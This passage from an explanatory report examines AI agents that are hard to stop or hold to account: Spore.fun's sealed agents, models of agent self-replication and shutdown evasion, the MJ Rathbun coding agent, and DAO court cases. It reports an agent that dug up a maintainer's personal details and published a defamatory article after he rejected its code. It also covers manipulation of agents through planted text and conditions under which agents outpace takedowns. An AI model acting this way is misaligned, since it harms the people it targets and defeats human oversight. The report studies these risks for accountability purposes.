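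The developers then wrote a patch that spread the parent's money over seven candidate tokens and kept the one that snipers had affected least. Ordinary users lost out again and complained of a "pre-announced rug" (in a rug, a token's makers take buyers' money and abandon it). In the next version, an agent issued candidates one after another, dropped any with suspicious early trading, and published the token's address only when the buying looked natural.

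Demand for memecoins mattered at least as much as these defences. Adam's and Eve's tokens attracted large sums almost immediately, before either agent had done much. Hu and Rong conclude that public excitement influenced the agents' chances more than anything in their genomes. They also mention a "meme-coin winter", a slump that would have hurt every agent at once because they all had the same source of income.

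Strangers could influence the agents without breaking into the hardware, because a TEE stops people from altering the program but not from sending it misleading text. An agent stored every reply and mention it received and used them when writing later posts, so trolls repeated an insult until the agent began to use it. One developer said spammers posted about "Betty's token" until an agent treated the token as its own.

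Adam and Eve had identical code but soon responded differently when a developer suggested letting the community contribute to their children's genomes. Adam posted that it wanted "no human-interaction features", while Eve welcomed the idea. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the model's randomness and the agents' different stored conversations, and do not treat it as evidence of intentions. Tong then decided to treat the two answers as policy and made separate rules for each family, with no protection against snipers for Adam's descendants and community proposals for Eve's.

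### Could the developers stop the agents?

*Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) states that even the original developers cannot terminate a Spore.fun agent or obtain its private key. Two earlier papers contradict the claim about termination. *Spore in the Wild* reports that the developers have a kill switch that can end any agent at will. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) quotes a developer who says his team added the switch. If an agent's market capitalization falls for two weeks, the server stops running it.

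The 2025 account is more reliable on this point because it comes from someone who worked on the switch. The developers may still be unable to extract an agent's key, in which case they could stop the agent but not spend its money. If the only copy of the key disappears with the agent, nobody can spend the balance. The comparison with Tornado Cash in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* therefore fits the agents' money but not the agents themselves. An authority that wanted to stop a Spore.fun agent in 2025 could have ordered Phala's developers to do it, although it might not have recovered any funds for victims.

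### Why people build agents they cannot control

For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu and colleagues interviewed thirteen people with experience deploying decentralized agents and analysed recordings of ten public talks and panels, mostly from a 2025 summit on agents and the Ethereum blockchain. Most of the interviewees were developers or founders at companies offering decentralized computing, blockchain games or similar services, and two were researchers. The speakers in the recordings included Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin.

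The main motive was distrust of other people. Crypto investors have often lost money when a project's founders suddenly sold their own tokens, and one developer said people trust an agent that holds its own keys because no human can sell off its tokens this way. Another said AIs will not trick people the way humans do, but this argument is weak because language models can produce false statements and strangers can manipulate them. Others disliked the power of large technology companies, or wanted an agent that would carry out a group's decisions without waiting for a person to sign a transaction.

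They worried mostly about what happens when a sealed agent misbehaves. One developer believed his team was legally responsible for an agent because it kept the agent running, even though someone else had launched the associated coin. Another said it is very hard to prove that an agent has shut down and will not start again elsewhere. Several pointed out that existing penalties would not deter an agent, which cannot feel pain or fear prison. Many had not anticipated these problems before deployment.

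A kill switch would help, but it restores the human control that the TEE was meant to remove. The interviewees proposed compromises, such as a panel that can veto unusual actions, or a group of keyholders who must agree before anyone can freeze or update an agent. One developer's system already lets whoever launches an agent choose between a single keyholder, several keyholders and a vote by a DAO. These arrangements let identifiable people intervene, but only if somebody sets them up before launch.

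The study is good evidence of what builders think, but it covers only a few of them. The interviewers found people by emailing known developers and asking for referrals, and many developers in this field keep their contact details private. The study does not cover people who bought the agents' tokens or anyone an agent had harmed.

### Infrastructural hardness

*Sovereign Agents* proposes comparing how difficult agents are to stop by their *infrastructural hardness*. Hu and Rong define this as the degree to which the systems an agent runs on resist collapse and resist being stopped or changed by one party. The same program has low hardness on an ordinary cloud server and high hardness in a TEE on a decentralized computing market.

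They divide the infrastructure into six layers: physical cables and data centres, internet protocols, the blockchain, the market that matches programs with machines, the TEE, and the agent itself. Hardness increases when more machines in more places run the program, when only the agent holds its keys, when changes require wide agreement, when the agent can pay for itself, and when nobody can alter its code. Earlier choices that are difficult to undo also increase it. Changing one layer affects every agent that relies on it.

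Hu and Rong place Spore.fun near the top of this scale and Truth Terminal lower, because X could suspend Truth Terminal's account. But Spore.fun's agents also relied on X and were subject to its rules. According to *Spore in the Wild*, X allows 2,400 posts per account per day, requires a verified phone number for developer access, and since April 2025 has banned accounts it considers inauthentic. *Sovereign Agents* also says that an agent remains vulnerable to failures at any layer, which implies that five strong layers cannot make up for a weak sixth.

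The paper also argues that no one at any layer ends up responsible. A cable company is not responsible for internet traffic, and the owner of a machine cannot see what runs inside its TEE, so each has a fair excuse. This is a problem for anyone seeking compensation, but it matters less for shutdown, because the owner can still unplug the machine once somebody has identified it.

### What still depends on a company

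An outsider who checks an agent's attestation relies on the hardware maker that signed it. Allen and colleagues point out that this means trusting the maker to have built the chip as promised and kept no copy of the secret key. If the maker stopped vouching for a chip, the agent could keep running but could no longer prove what code it was running.

Phala developed Spore.fun and supplied its computing. An agent that depends on one host normally stops for good when the host stops running it, and Phala has described a way around this with Fairblock, a company that stores encrypted data across a network. The TEE generates the agent's key, encrypts it and sends pieces to the network, and a smart contract starts the recovery if the TEE fails. Phala presents this as protection against accidents, but it would also make switching off the machine a less reliable way to stop the agent.

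TEE_HEE depended on an outside model provider because its model did not run inside its TEE. It sent its requests to OpenRouter, a service that gives software access to many companies' models. OpenRouter could have cut it off or returned altered answers. According to Hu and Rong, Spore.fun's model ran in Phala's own cluster, which removed this dependence but increased the reliance on Phala.

Losing its X account would not stop a Spore.fun agent's program, but the agent would lose its main way of finding buyers for its token.

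Agents often use stablecoins, tokens whose value is tied to a currency such as the dollar. Allen and colleagues note that Circle and Tether, the largest issuers, can freeze their tokens and do so in response to sanctions. An agent can avoid this by holding ether or SOL, but its ability to pay rent then depends on the price of those coins.

One developer Hu and colleagues interviewed said most agents would collapse if somebody cut off their data feeds or access to outside services. He thought an agent contained entirely in smart contracts would be much harder to stop, but computing costs rule that out for now.

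### Four levels of independence

An agent would have to overcome several of these dependencies to survive attempts to stop it. Qu and colleagues define four levels of independence, and an agent becomes harder to stop at each higher level.

| Level | What the agent can do | What still stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carries out long tasks with accounts and money from a sponsor | Ending its process or cancelling its logins |
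| 2. Economically self-sustained | Controls its own money and earns enough to cover its costs | Closing the host or account it depends on |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Rents new machines and moves its keys, memory and rules to them | Removing copies faster than it starts new ones |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Changes, tests and installs its own tools and methods | No single organization acting alone |

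An agent reaches the second level when its expected revenue at least covers its costs (E[R] ≥ C). Suppose an agent costs $30 a day to run, earns $25 a day and has $600 in its wallet when its launcher leaves. It loses $5 a day, so it can run for 120 days. With no income, it would last 20 days.

That end date can still change after the launcher leaves, because anyone who knows the wallet's address can send it money. A gift of $150 would pay for another 30 days, and neither the launcher nor the agent could refuse it. Strangers sent unsolicited tokens to Truth Terminal and Lobstar Wilde, and people who own an agent's token have a financial reason to keep it running. If cheaper computing cut the agent's costs to $25 a day, there would be no end date. An abandoned agent can therefore become self-supporting because of a price cut, without anyone deciding to keep it running.

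Qu and colleagues write the condition for the third level as λ_spawn > λ_takedown, meaning that new copies start faster than others shut copies down. For example, an agent might have ten copies running and start four more each week. If hosting companies remove three a week, the number keeps growing, but if they remove five, the last copy is gone after ten weeks. People trying to stop the agent have to remove copies faster than it makes them, but they don't have to find every copy on the same day.

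Reproducing did not make Spore.fun's agents persistent in this sense. Each child was a new agent with its own token, rather than a copy that could continue its parent's work with the same keys and memory. They also all ran on Phala's cluster, so a single host could have stopped every generation.

Qu and colleagues describe three ways to control the copies' money. Each copy can have its own wallet, all copies can share one that the launcher set up, or each can keep its own and pay part of its surplus to the launcher. They expect the second and third to appear first, because both earn the launcher money. A launcher with access to a shared wallet can stop the copies from spreading by emptying it. Investigators can follow payments to a launcher, but they have no such trail when the launcher takes nothing.

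### How close real agents are

Qu and colleagues take their 2.5 per cent success rate from the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 benchmark of complete freelance projects in fields such as 3D animation, game development and architectural design. An agent could score this low and still break even by doing one cheap task well.

Qu and colleagues also cite a developer who reported on LinkedIn that his agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At the lowest running cost they mention, about $1 an hour, running an agent for a week costs about $168, so an agent with those earnings would break even. Nobody has confirmed the developer's figures, and his agent's actual costs may have been higher. Qu and colleagues say that existing benchmarks do not measure revenue and costs together, which is necessary to test the break-even condition.

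Most agents with wallets have not earned their money from work. According to Qu and colleagues, they usually depend on issuing memecoins, which leaves them exposed to changes in one platform's rules. They can still build up large reserves this way. At $30 a day, the $114,072 in the original Spore.fun agent's wallet would pay for more than ten years of running if the balance kept its value. A large reserve can matter more than breaking even for an agent that nobody is looking after.

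Allen and colleagues warn that someone might release an *unstoppable autonomous agent* on purpose, or that an agent doing ordinary work might escape its restricted environment and copy itself. They worry that even an agent built for a harmless purpose could do damage, because developers often fail to specify exactly what they want, and because gaining resources and avoiding shutdown help with many different goals. Their survey describes detecting and stopping such agents on decentralized infrastructure as an unsolved research problem, and does not claim that one already exists.

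The evidence they cite on self-copying is mixed. Pan and colleagues found that existing models could create a separate, working copy of themselves on the same machine. Black and colleagues tested whether models could spread to outside machines, which is harder. The models managed many of the steps, including renting cloud servers and writing programs that spread themselves, but not the whole process. Identity checks were a particular obstacle.

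The failures Black and colleagues reported in 2025 are weak evidence that current models would fail, because models have improved a great deal since then. Allen and colleagues note that the length of task an agent can finish alone has doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs that the pace is increasing. They also cite Anthropic's Mythos model, which can find and exploit previously unknown security flaws without help.

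Identity checks may remain a barrier to agents for longer than technical obstacles, because an agent can't get a passport by becoming better at coding. An agent with money might hire someone to get past the checks. Qu and colleagues point to RentaHuman, a platform on which agents can already pay people to do physical tasks. Anyone who opened a hosting account for an agent would leave their own name with the hosting company, where investigators could find it.

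## The anonymous coding agent that attacked a volunteer maintainer

In February 2026, whoever launched an agent called MJ Rathbun stayed anonymous and kept full control of it, unlike Spore.fun's builders, who gave their names and tried to give up control of their agents. MJ Rathbun used the account crabby-rathbun on GitHub, a website where programmers store and review code, and ran on OpenClaw, the same framework as Lobstar Wilde.

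### A refused contribution and a hostile article

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, and helps decide which outside changes the project accepts. Shambaugh (2026) explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project required every new contribution to involve a human who understood the code, because low-quality AI-written code had been flooding in.

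On the evening of Tuesday 10 February 2026, the agent began a long run of activity on GitHub, during which it sent matplotlib a pull request (a proposed change to the code) for a small speed improvement. The request addressed a task labelled "Good first issue" (Willison 2026). Shambaugh had written up the task as practice for beginners, and spent longer on the write-up than the fix would have taken. He closed the request. According to *WTF*, Mossdorf's report for the German technology site heise, Shambaugh's explanation began with what the agent's own website disclosed about it.

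Eight hours into its run, on 11 February, the agent published a roughly 1,100-word article about him on its blog. It had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and looked up personal information about him. It accused him of prejudice and of fearing that AI would make him worthless, and it presented invented details as fact. The next day the agent apologized on GitHub and promised to read projects' policies before contributing, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). The article stayed online.

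The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and depended too much on the machine running the code, so they would have refused the same code from a person. Even so, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog.

The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site admitted the error, and the reporter apologized. Shambaugh sees the episode as accountability working, because readers knew which publication and which reporter to blame. In MJ Rathbun's case, there was no known person to complain to.

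### Six days without an owner

Shambaugh published his first account on 12 February. A day later the agent was still active on GitHub and nobody had claimed it.

The following week Shambaugh published a record of the agent's activity, using a method that a reader, Robert Lehmann, had shown him. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, until the morning of Friday 13 February. He also looked at the times of day when it was busiest, but these probably reflected when American users were awake, because much of its activity consisted of replies. Another reader traced the agent's profile photo to Mary Jane Rathbun, a zoologist who studied crustaceans and died in 1943.

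Shambaugh then asked everyone who ran an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. He offered to accept an anonymous message if the sender included a unique key and then posted the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would let the owner prove control of the accounts without giving a name.

The operator came forward about 17 February, six days after the article appeared, and published a statement on the agent's blog. Shambaugh takes the post as a sign that its writer had access to the blog, but it does not identify the writer. He found clues to the person's location and demographic group but chose not to publish them because he thought a witch-hunt would be unproductive. In Weiss's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, an interview he gave to a magazine for actuaries on 9 March, he still described the operator as anonymous.

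### What the operator said about supervision

The operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. They told the agent to find bugs, fix them and submit the fixes. It scheduled its own reminders to check for replies and look for new projects, and it blogged about its work so that the operator could read about it there instead of receiving messages.

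When someone commented on its code, the agent reported back to the operator, who says they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator says they neither ordered the article nor read it before publication. When the agent reported the criticism that followed, they say, they told it only to act more professionally. They did not explain why they let the agent run for six more days. Shambaugh calls their apology half-hearted.

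The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md, the file where OpenClaw stores an agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down when right, to always support free speech, and not to be an asshole. The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, with none of the elaborate tricks that people normally use to get past a model's safety training.

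Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote the article without being told to, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. In favour of the first explanation, the agent produced two posts of about 1,000 words each faster than a person could have researched and written them. The operator's statement also differs in style from the agent's posts, with spelling mistakes and a different kind of apostrophe.

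But the operator's account comes from an anonymous person who has a reason to play down their part and could have invented the SOUL.md file. Someone also created a cryptocurrency token called RATHBUN within two hours of the story spreading on the forum Hacker News, so people could make money from the publicity, though Shambaugh suspects that unconnected opportunists created the token.

The 59-hour record makes it very unlikely that a person typed everything, but it would look the same if the operator had sent one short instruction to retaliate during the first eight hours. Only the operator's message logs could show whether that happened, and no outsider has seen them. The answer may matter less than it seems for deciding who is responsible for the article, because California's AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

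### Why an OpenClaw agent leaves so few traces

None of this required much skill. According to *The Lobster in the Machine*, a United Nations University article, OpenClaw made agents available to anyone who can type a WhatsApp message, without programming. OpenClaw is free, open-source software that people install on their own machines, so its makers do not run the agents and cannot switch them off. Shambaugh estimated in February that hundreds of thousands of personal computers already had it installed.

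The operator can run the agent on their own machine or a rented one. Willison describes people buying a separate Mac Mini for OpenClaw so that it cannot damage their main computer. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes starting agents on a cloud company's servers with a single command. The cloud company has a customer record for a rented server. With a home computer, the best lead may be the internet address from which the agent connected.

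MJ Rathbun had its own accounts and ran in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the rest of the system. The operator chose this setup to keep personal data from leaking, a sensible precaution for anyone running an agent. It also kept the operator's name off everything the agent published.

The GitHub account revealed little more. GitHub requires a valid email address at sign-up, but a real name is optional for free personal accounts. Its terms of service effective 27 April 2026 do not allow software to open an account. A person may open a "machine account" for automated tasks and is then responsible for whatever the machine does. Under these rules, a human is responsible for every agent on GitHub, but someone viewing the account cannot tell who that person is, and GitHub itself may have only an email address and some connection records.

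The operator also switched between models from several companies, so that no company had a full picture of what the agent was doing. Each would have received requests from one of its customers, many of them for ordinary coding work. If the operator had run an open-weight model on their own machine, no model company would have received any requests.

### What Shambaugh could do about it

**Reporting the agent to GitHub** was the quickest way to limit the damage, and it did not require knowing who the operator was. The agent posted its code, comments and blog through GitHub, which may remove content that breaks the law or its terms and may close accounts. Closing the account would have stopped the agent from posting there but left the program running, and the operator could have tried again with another email address. Shambaugh contacted GitHub but asked its staff not to delete the account,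 because he wanted a public record of what had happened.

A subpoena to GitHub might identify the account holder. In the United States, a subpoena is a legal demand for evidence that can compel a person to hand over records. According to GitHub's *2016 Transparency Report*, it needs no judge's review and can come from a party to a civil case. GitHub requires a subpoena before it discloses a name, an email address or an internet address, and a court order or a warrant before it discloses access logs. GitHub's *Guidelines for Legal Requests of User Data* state that it also tells the account holder about the request unless the law forbids this, so an operator would probably learn that someone was looking for them.

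One subpoena would rarely be enough to identify the person behind an agent. Shambaugh told Weiss that GitHub would likely supply an email address, and the email company would then supply a further detail that might eventually lead to a person. The search fails if any company in the chain holds false details or no longer has the records. He also thought that a process lasting a couple of years was too slow when one person can run many agents.

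Such requests used to be rare. GitHub received 13 civil subpoenas in 2018 (*2018 Transparency Report*, 2019) and processed 8 in 2019 (*2019 Transparency Report*, 2020). Those figures predate AI agents and cover every kind of dispute.

People have sometimes avoided the need for a subpoena by filing false copyright complaints to identify an anonymous user, The Intercept (2023) reported. To contest a complaint, the user must give a name and address, which GitHub passes on to the person who complained. GitHub warns that a false complaint can have legal consequences. The method also works only if the target replies, and an operator who wanted to stay hidden could let the content come down.

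To unmask the operator with a civil subpoena, Shambaugh would have needed a lawsuit, and so a claim worth bringing, such as defamation. He called the article defamatory in his blog posts, but by March he told Weiss that he did not consider it libellous. He said the untrue parts did not seriously damage his reputation, and much of the rest was speculation about his motives. Shambaugh is an engineer, and no court has considered the question. A plaintiff would also have to deliver court papers to somebody with no known name or address, a problem US regulators faced when they sued the Ooki DAO.

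**Shambaugh could have asked the model's provider to cut the agent off.** He would first have had to find out which companies' models the agent was using. A company could then have searched for the account that produced the article, if it had kept the text of its customers' requests. Because the operator used several providers, losing one would not have stopped the agent.

According to two readers of Shambaugh's blog, strangers tried a cruder version of this by covering the agent's GitHub pages with a string of text that makes Anthropic's Claude models refuse to continue. The string would have worked only while the agent was using Claude. The readers thought it was also why chatbots kept breaking off when Shambaugh asked them to research his case.

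Shambaugh published his version of events within a day, appealed publicly to the operator, and asked them to shut the agent down once they had come forward. He mentions no subpoena, lawsuit or request to a model company in his posts or interview. The agent's GitHub account was no longer active by the day before his final post, and in a March interview with him, Weiss described the agent as having been shut down.

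### An agent its operator could always stop

For six days MJ Rathbun fitted the definition of an ownerless agent, because nobody could find the person who had launched it. In Hu and Rong's terms, it had an accountability gap but no incapacitation gap, since its operator could have turned off the virtual machine on the first evening. The operator could also oversee the agent by reading its reports and sending it instructions, but had told it not to bother them.

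A court order against this operator would therefore have worked if the court had known whom to address. A reliable record linking the account to a person would have solved most of the problem. The same record would have added little for Spore.fun's sealed agents, because their developers were already known but may have had no way to access the agents' money.

The outcome also depended on luck. The agent identified itself as an AI on its website, its target understood the technology, and its operator followed the news and eventually answered. If the operator had lost interest after the first week, the agent could have kept submitting code and writing about the people who rejected it until its machine failed or the model accounts ran out of credit.

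## The Ooki DAO case: suing an organization with no address or officers

The Ooki DAO was a group of token holders who ran a trading platform without an office, directors or anyone authorized to receive legal papers. When the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures and similar contracts, sued it in September 2022, a federal court in San Francisco had to decide how anyone could sue such a defendant. The DAO didn't use AI, but a person harmed by an ownerless agent would face much the same problem.

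### How a company gave away its platform

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner founded bZeroX, a company that from June 2019 ran a set of smart contracts called the bZx Protocol. Anyone with a crypto wallet could use it to bet borrowed money on the price of one cryptocurrency against another. A trader who expected ether to rise against DAI, a dollar stablecoin, could put up collateral and take a position that would gain five times the rise. US law allows such trades with the general public only on exchanges registered with the CFTC, and the firms that take the orders must register and check who their customers are. bZeroX did not register or check its customers' identities, and its website advertised the lack of identity checks as an advantage.

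The company held "administrator keys" that let it rewrite the contracts, pause trading and withdrawals, and move the funds. In February 2020, after someone manipulated prices on the platform, it used the keys to stop trading and repair the code. On 23 August 2021 it handed the keys to a DAO made up of holders of the protocol's voting tokens, and the DAO renamed itself Ooki that December. Members discussed proposals on an online forum, tested support with a non-binding "snapshot" vote, and then voted on the blockchain. The platform kept running as before and charged the same kinds of fees.

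The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and Civil Monetary Penalties* (2022) quotes one of the founders telling users on a call before the transfer that, when regulators demanded compliance, there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community". The CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings*, which settled its case against the company and the founders, identifies the speaker as Kistner. His statement is unusually direct evidence that the founders made the transfer partly to escape enforcement, though other token holders may have had different reasons for joining. Kistner was also wrong that nothing could be done, because the community could do everything the company had done with the keys, including pausing trading.

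bZeroX, Bean and Kistner settled on the day the CFTC sued the DAO. CFTC (2022) put the penalty at $250,000. The settlement covered the founders' conduct after the transfer too, on the ground that they had voted their tokens to run the protocol.

### Papers in a help box

A US court cannot proceed against a defendant until the plaintiff has served it by formally delivering the summons and complaint. The CFTC could not find an address for the DAO or anyone entitled to accept papers for it. On the day it sued, it submitted the documents through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice on the forum. The DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group for decentralized finance, described the box as a pop-up that invited visitors to "Ask us anything, or share your feedback". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2022) accepted this as service in a one-page order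 of 3 October.

The DAO never answered, but four outside groups asked Judge William Orrick to reconsider. They were the DeFi Education Fund, LeXpunK (a community of lawyers and developers), and the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz. They argued that neither the chat box nor the forum was likely to reach the token holders who had voted. They said the CFTC should have served individual members, or sued unnamed "Doe" defendants and used the court's powers to identify them. They also feared, correctly, that nobody would appear in court to contest the CFTC's legal theory.

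At a hearing on 7 December, the CFTC mentioned for the first time that Bean and Kistner still held tokens. Five days later, Orrick's *Order to Serve Individuals or Show Cause* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022) required the agency to serve both men or explain why it couldn't. Their lawyer accepted the papers for them only as individuals and said that neither could vote his tokens any more.

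Orrick explained his reasoning on 20 December in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022). California's special rule for serving associations presupposes that the association has an address. When no other rule fits, a court may approve any method "reasonably calculated to give actual notice". US courts had allowed service by email since at least 2002, and a few had allowed it through Facebook. The forum was suitable because the DAO's members debated proposals there before voting. They had also plainly heard about the case, since they discussed it on the forum, the DAO's Twitter account mentioned it, and members held a snapshot vote on how to respond.

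### An entity or a technology?

The outside groups' broadest objection was that a DAO is a technology, so suing one is like suing the internet. According to The Block's *CFTC and crypto lawyers duke it out over service in Ooki DAO case* (2022), Orrick replied at the hearing that the CFTC seemed to be suing "an entity, not a technology". In writing, he reasoned that the CFTC could have sued bZeroX for the way it used the keys to run the protocol, so it could sue the group that took them over. He limited this reasoning to "this specific case".

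California law recognizes an unincorporated association where two or more people join by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose. They must also act under a common name, in circumstances where fairness requires a court to treat the group as a legal entity. The objectors disputed nearly every part of this:

- **Consent.** They said that people casting different votes at different times had not agreed on anything. Orrick answered that the consent in question is consent to join, and anyone who didn't want the power that came with a token could sell it or give it away.
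- **Lawful purpose.** They cited rulings that street gangs are not associations because their purpose is criminal. Orrick replied that running a commodity exchange is legal if the operator follows the rules.
- **Fairness.** The protocol was operating without the registration that federal law requires, and Orrick concluded that "someone must be responsible".

He also counted as members the people who held tokens but never voted, reasoning that the point of holding a token was to be able to vote. This is the weakest step in his argument, because people also buy such tokens to resell them. He noted, however, that nobody had offered him another reason for holding one.

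CFTC Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented from the decision to sue, in part because she thought the agency lacked the statutory authority, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *CFTC Brings First-of-its-Kind Lawsuit Against a Decentralized Autonomous Organization* (2022).

### The default judgment

Somebody would have had to step forward in the DAO's name to defend the case, and Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* cites this as a reason nobody did. When a defendant doesn't appear, a US court can treat the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and enter a default judgment, as Orrick did on 8 June 2023.

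The judge gave his reasons in the *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023). The commodities statute applies to any "person", which it defines to include associations, so it applied to the DAO. The court had jurisdiction because token holders had voted from inside the United States and the founders had promoted the protocol there. He also wrote that the founders had "admitted" to running the platform unlawfully. That overstates the settlement, which they signed without admitting or denying anything, although they agreed that the CFTC could rely on its findings in other cases.

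The penalty was $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations: offering illegal leveraged trades, taking orders without registering, and failing to check customers' identities. By comparison, bZeroX had reported collecting about $550,000 in fees before the transfer.

The *Judgment* (2023) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California permanently bars the DAO from offering such trades outside a registered exchange and from trading commodity contracts itself. The DAO must also take down every web page, at ooki.com or elsewhere, through which it offers these trades in the United States, and ask its web host or domain registrar to remove them.

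The judgment also binds companies that were not defendants. Once it has actual notice of the order, any firm that provides web hosting or domain registration in the United States for the DAO's trading sites must remove the pages it controls, preserve documents relating to ooki.com and any near-identical site, and immediately tell the CFTC's lawyers about any other site run by or for the DAO. These requirements could work even if every token holder ignored the court. The outside groups opposed removing the website. Orrick replied that the public reached the protocol through it, so closing it might be the only way to give the injunction any effect.

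### What the judgment achieved

The day after the ruling, the CFTC's enforcement director, Ian McGinley, described it as a wake-up call for anyone hoping to use a DAO as a shield, and CFTC (2023) called the decision precedent-setting. Blockworks is more cautious about its value as a precedent because nobody had argued the DAO's side.

Orrick's orders set out what had to happen, but they are not evidence that ooki.com closed, trading stopped or anyone paid. Closing the website was the easiest part to enforce, because a US host or registrar that received the order had to act. Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO With Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem* points out that the order did not require anyone to shut down the protocol itself. The judgment doesn't mention the administrator keys either, although token holders could have voted to use them to pause trading. The protocol ran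 on at least three blockchains, and closing the website would not have stopped its contracts. Unless token holders voted to pause trading, anyone able to send transactions to the contracts directly could have continued.

Collecting the money depended on people whom the CFTC had said it could not identify. *Ooki DAO Default Judgment*, a commentary by the law firm Kramer Levin, describes the difficulty of linking governance tokens to individuals and calls collection the real test of whether a DAO can be "enforcement proof". The DAO had a treasury of fees, but its members controlled it by vote, and the judgment does not order any third party to hand it over. The founders were the obvious people to pursue because, according to the CFTC's 2023 statement, its settlement order had found them liable, as members, for debts arising from the DAO's violations.

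### When token holders answer personally

Orrick accepted that the CFTC could sue the DAO without suing its members, but he doubted that it could make individual holders pay what the DAO owed. Private plaintiffs have gone further by arguing that a DAO is a general partnership, in which each partner can be liable for all the partnership's debts. A person can become a partner without signing anything.

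*Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* concerned the same protocol. In November 2021 a thief tricked one of its developers into giving up access and stole users' money, and some of the users sued. In March 2023 a federal court in southern California let the partnership claim go ahead. The law firm Proskauer reads the ruling to mean that anyone who held the governance token at the relevant time could be liable for the DAO's wrongs, jointly with the others and for the full amount. The court decided only that the complaint made a valid claim if its allegations were true.

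*Samuels v. Lido DAO* involved richer defendants. Lido runs a service that lets holders of ether earn rewards for helping to secure the Ethereum blockchain. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that Samuels bought Lido's tokens on an exchange, sold them at a loss, and sued the DAO and its large investors over the sale of unregistered securities. On 18 November 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria held that Lido could be a partnership under California law, which applies to people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners, "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership". The Defiant's *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable for Lido DAO's Actions* reproduces this passage from the judge.

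Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025) reports that Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly had to stay in the case because the complaint alleged that they took part in governing the DAO. The claim against Robot Ventures failed because the complaint contained no such allegation. This account is more exact than The Defiant's, which lists all four investors as partners. Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz had opposed the CFTC's theory in the Ooki case two years earlier, and Paradigm had argued there that voting alone should not make a participant liable.

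Whether Lido is a partnership depends on evidence the court had not yet heard. In September 2025 the court ruled that the right to move the dispute to private arbitration had lapsed after months of litigation, according to Duane Morris' *Key Crypto Class Action Trends, Rulings* (2025).

The two rulings differ on whether holding a token is enough to make someone liable. If it is, thousands of small buyers could owe money for decisions they never noticed. If liability requires taking part, members have a reason not to vote. Few vote already, and even lower turnout could make it harder for a DAO to stop a harmful agent.

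### Defendants known only by a wallet

Courts have also let plaintiffs serve legal papers on a person known only by a blockchain address. In 2022 a New York court let LCX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had lost about $8 million to a hacker, serve its papers by sending a token with a link to the documents to the wallet that held the stolen money. That year the English High Court allowed service by both token and email in *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown*, a case brought by a man who had lost his savings to a fake trading site.

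English courts also grant injunctions against "persons unknown", whom the order identifies by what they have done. In *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019), an insurer had paid a ransom in bitcoin for a hacked client and traced most of it to an account at the exchange Bitfinex. The High Court treated the bitcoin as property and issued an injunction against whoever held it. Such an order has practical effect when an exchange holds the money, because the exchange can freeze the account.

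The English approach doesn't work when nobody can tell the defendant about the case. In *Cameron v Liverpool Victoria*, also from 2019, the UK Supreme Court refused to let a woman sue an untraced hit-and-run driver as a person unknown, because nobody had any way to notify the driver. By contrast, a claimant can sue unnamed squatters because someone can go to the land and deliver the papers to them.

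### What would carry over to an agent

Orrick's reasoning would work best against an agent that a DAO runs by vote. The DAO's members would have a common name, a shared purpose and probably a forum where they read notices, and a court order against them would have some effect if they held keys that could pause the agent. Spore.fun partly fits this description because its token holders voted on proposals about new agents, but the developers held the kill switch. People who split an agent's earnings might also be partners if they ran it together as a business. Owning a memecoin is a much weaker basis for suing holders as a group. GOAT holders, for example, have no vote over Truth Terminal and have not agreed to govern anything together.

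An agent like MJ Rathbun, with a single anonymous operator, has no group behind it to treat as an association, so a plaintiff would have to sue the operator as a Doe defendant or a person unknown. The plaintiff could send the papers to the agent's email account or wallet, but this would give notice only if a human looked there. An operator who had told the agent not to bother them might never find out about the case, even if the agent read the summons and replied to it.

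The method fails completely for an agent whose launcher is gone, whose keys are sealed and whose earnings go to nobody. The commodities statute counts individuals, associations, partnerships, corporations and trusts as "persons", and software by itself is none of these. The orders to web hosts and registrars would still be the most useful part of the Ooki judgment to copy, but Orrick attached them to an injunction against a defendant. Without a defendant, an authority would need another legal basis for ordering a host to act, such as the seizure powers US prosecutors have used against botnets (networks of hijacked computers).

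## Tornado Cash: code nobody could stop and developers who were prosecuted

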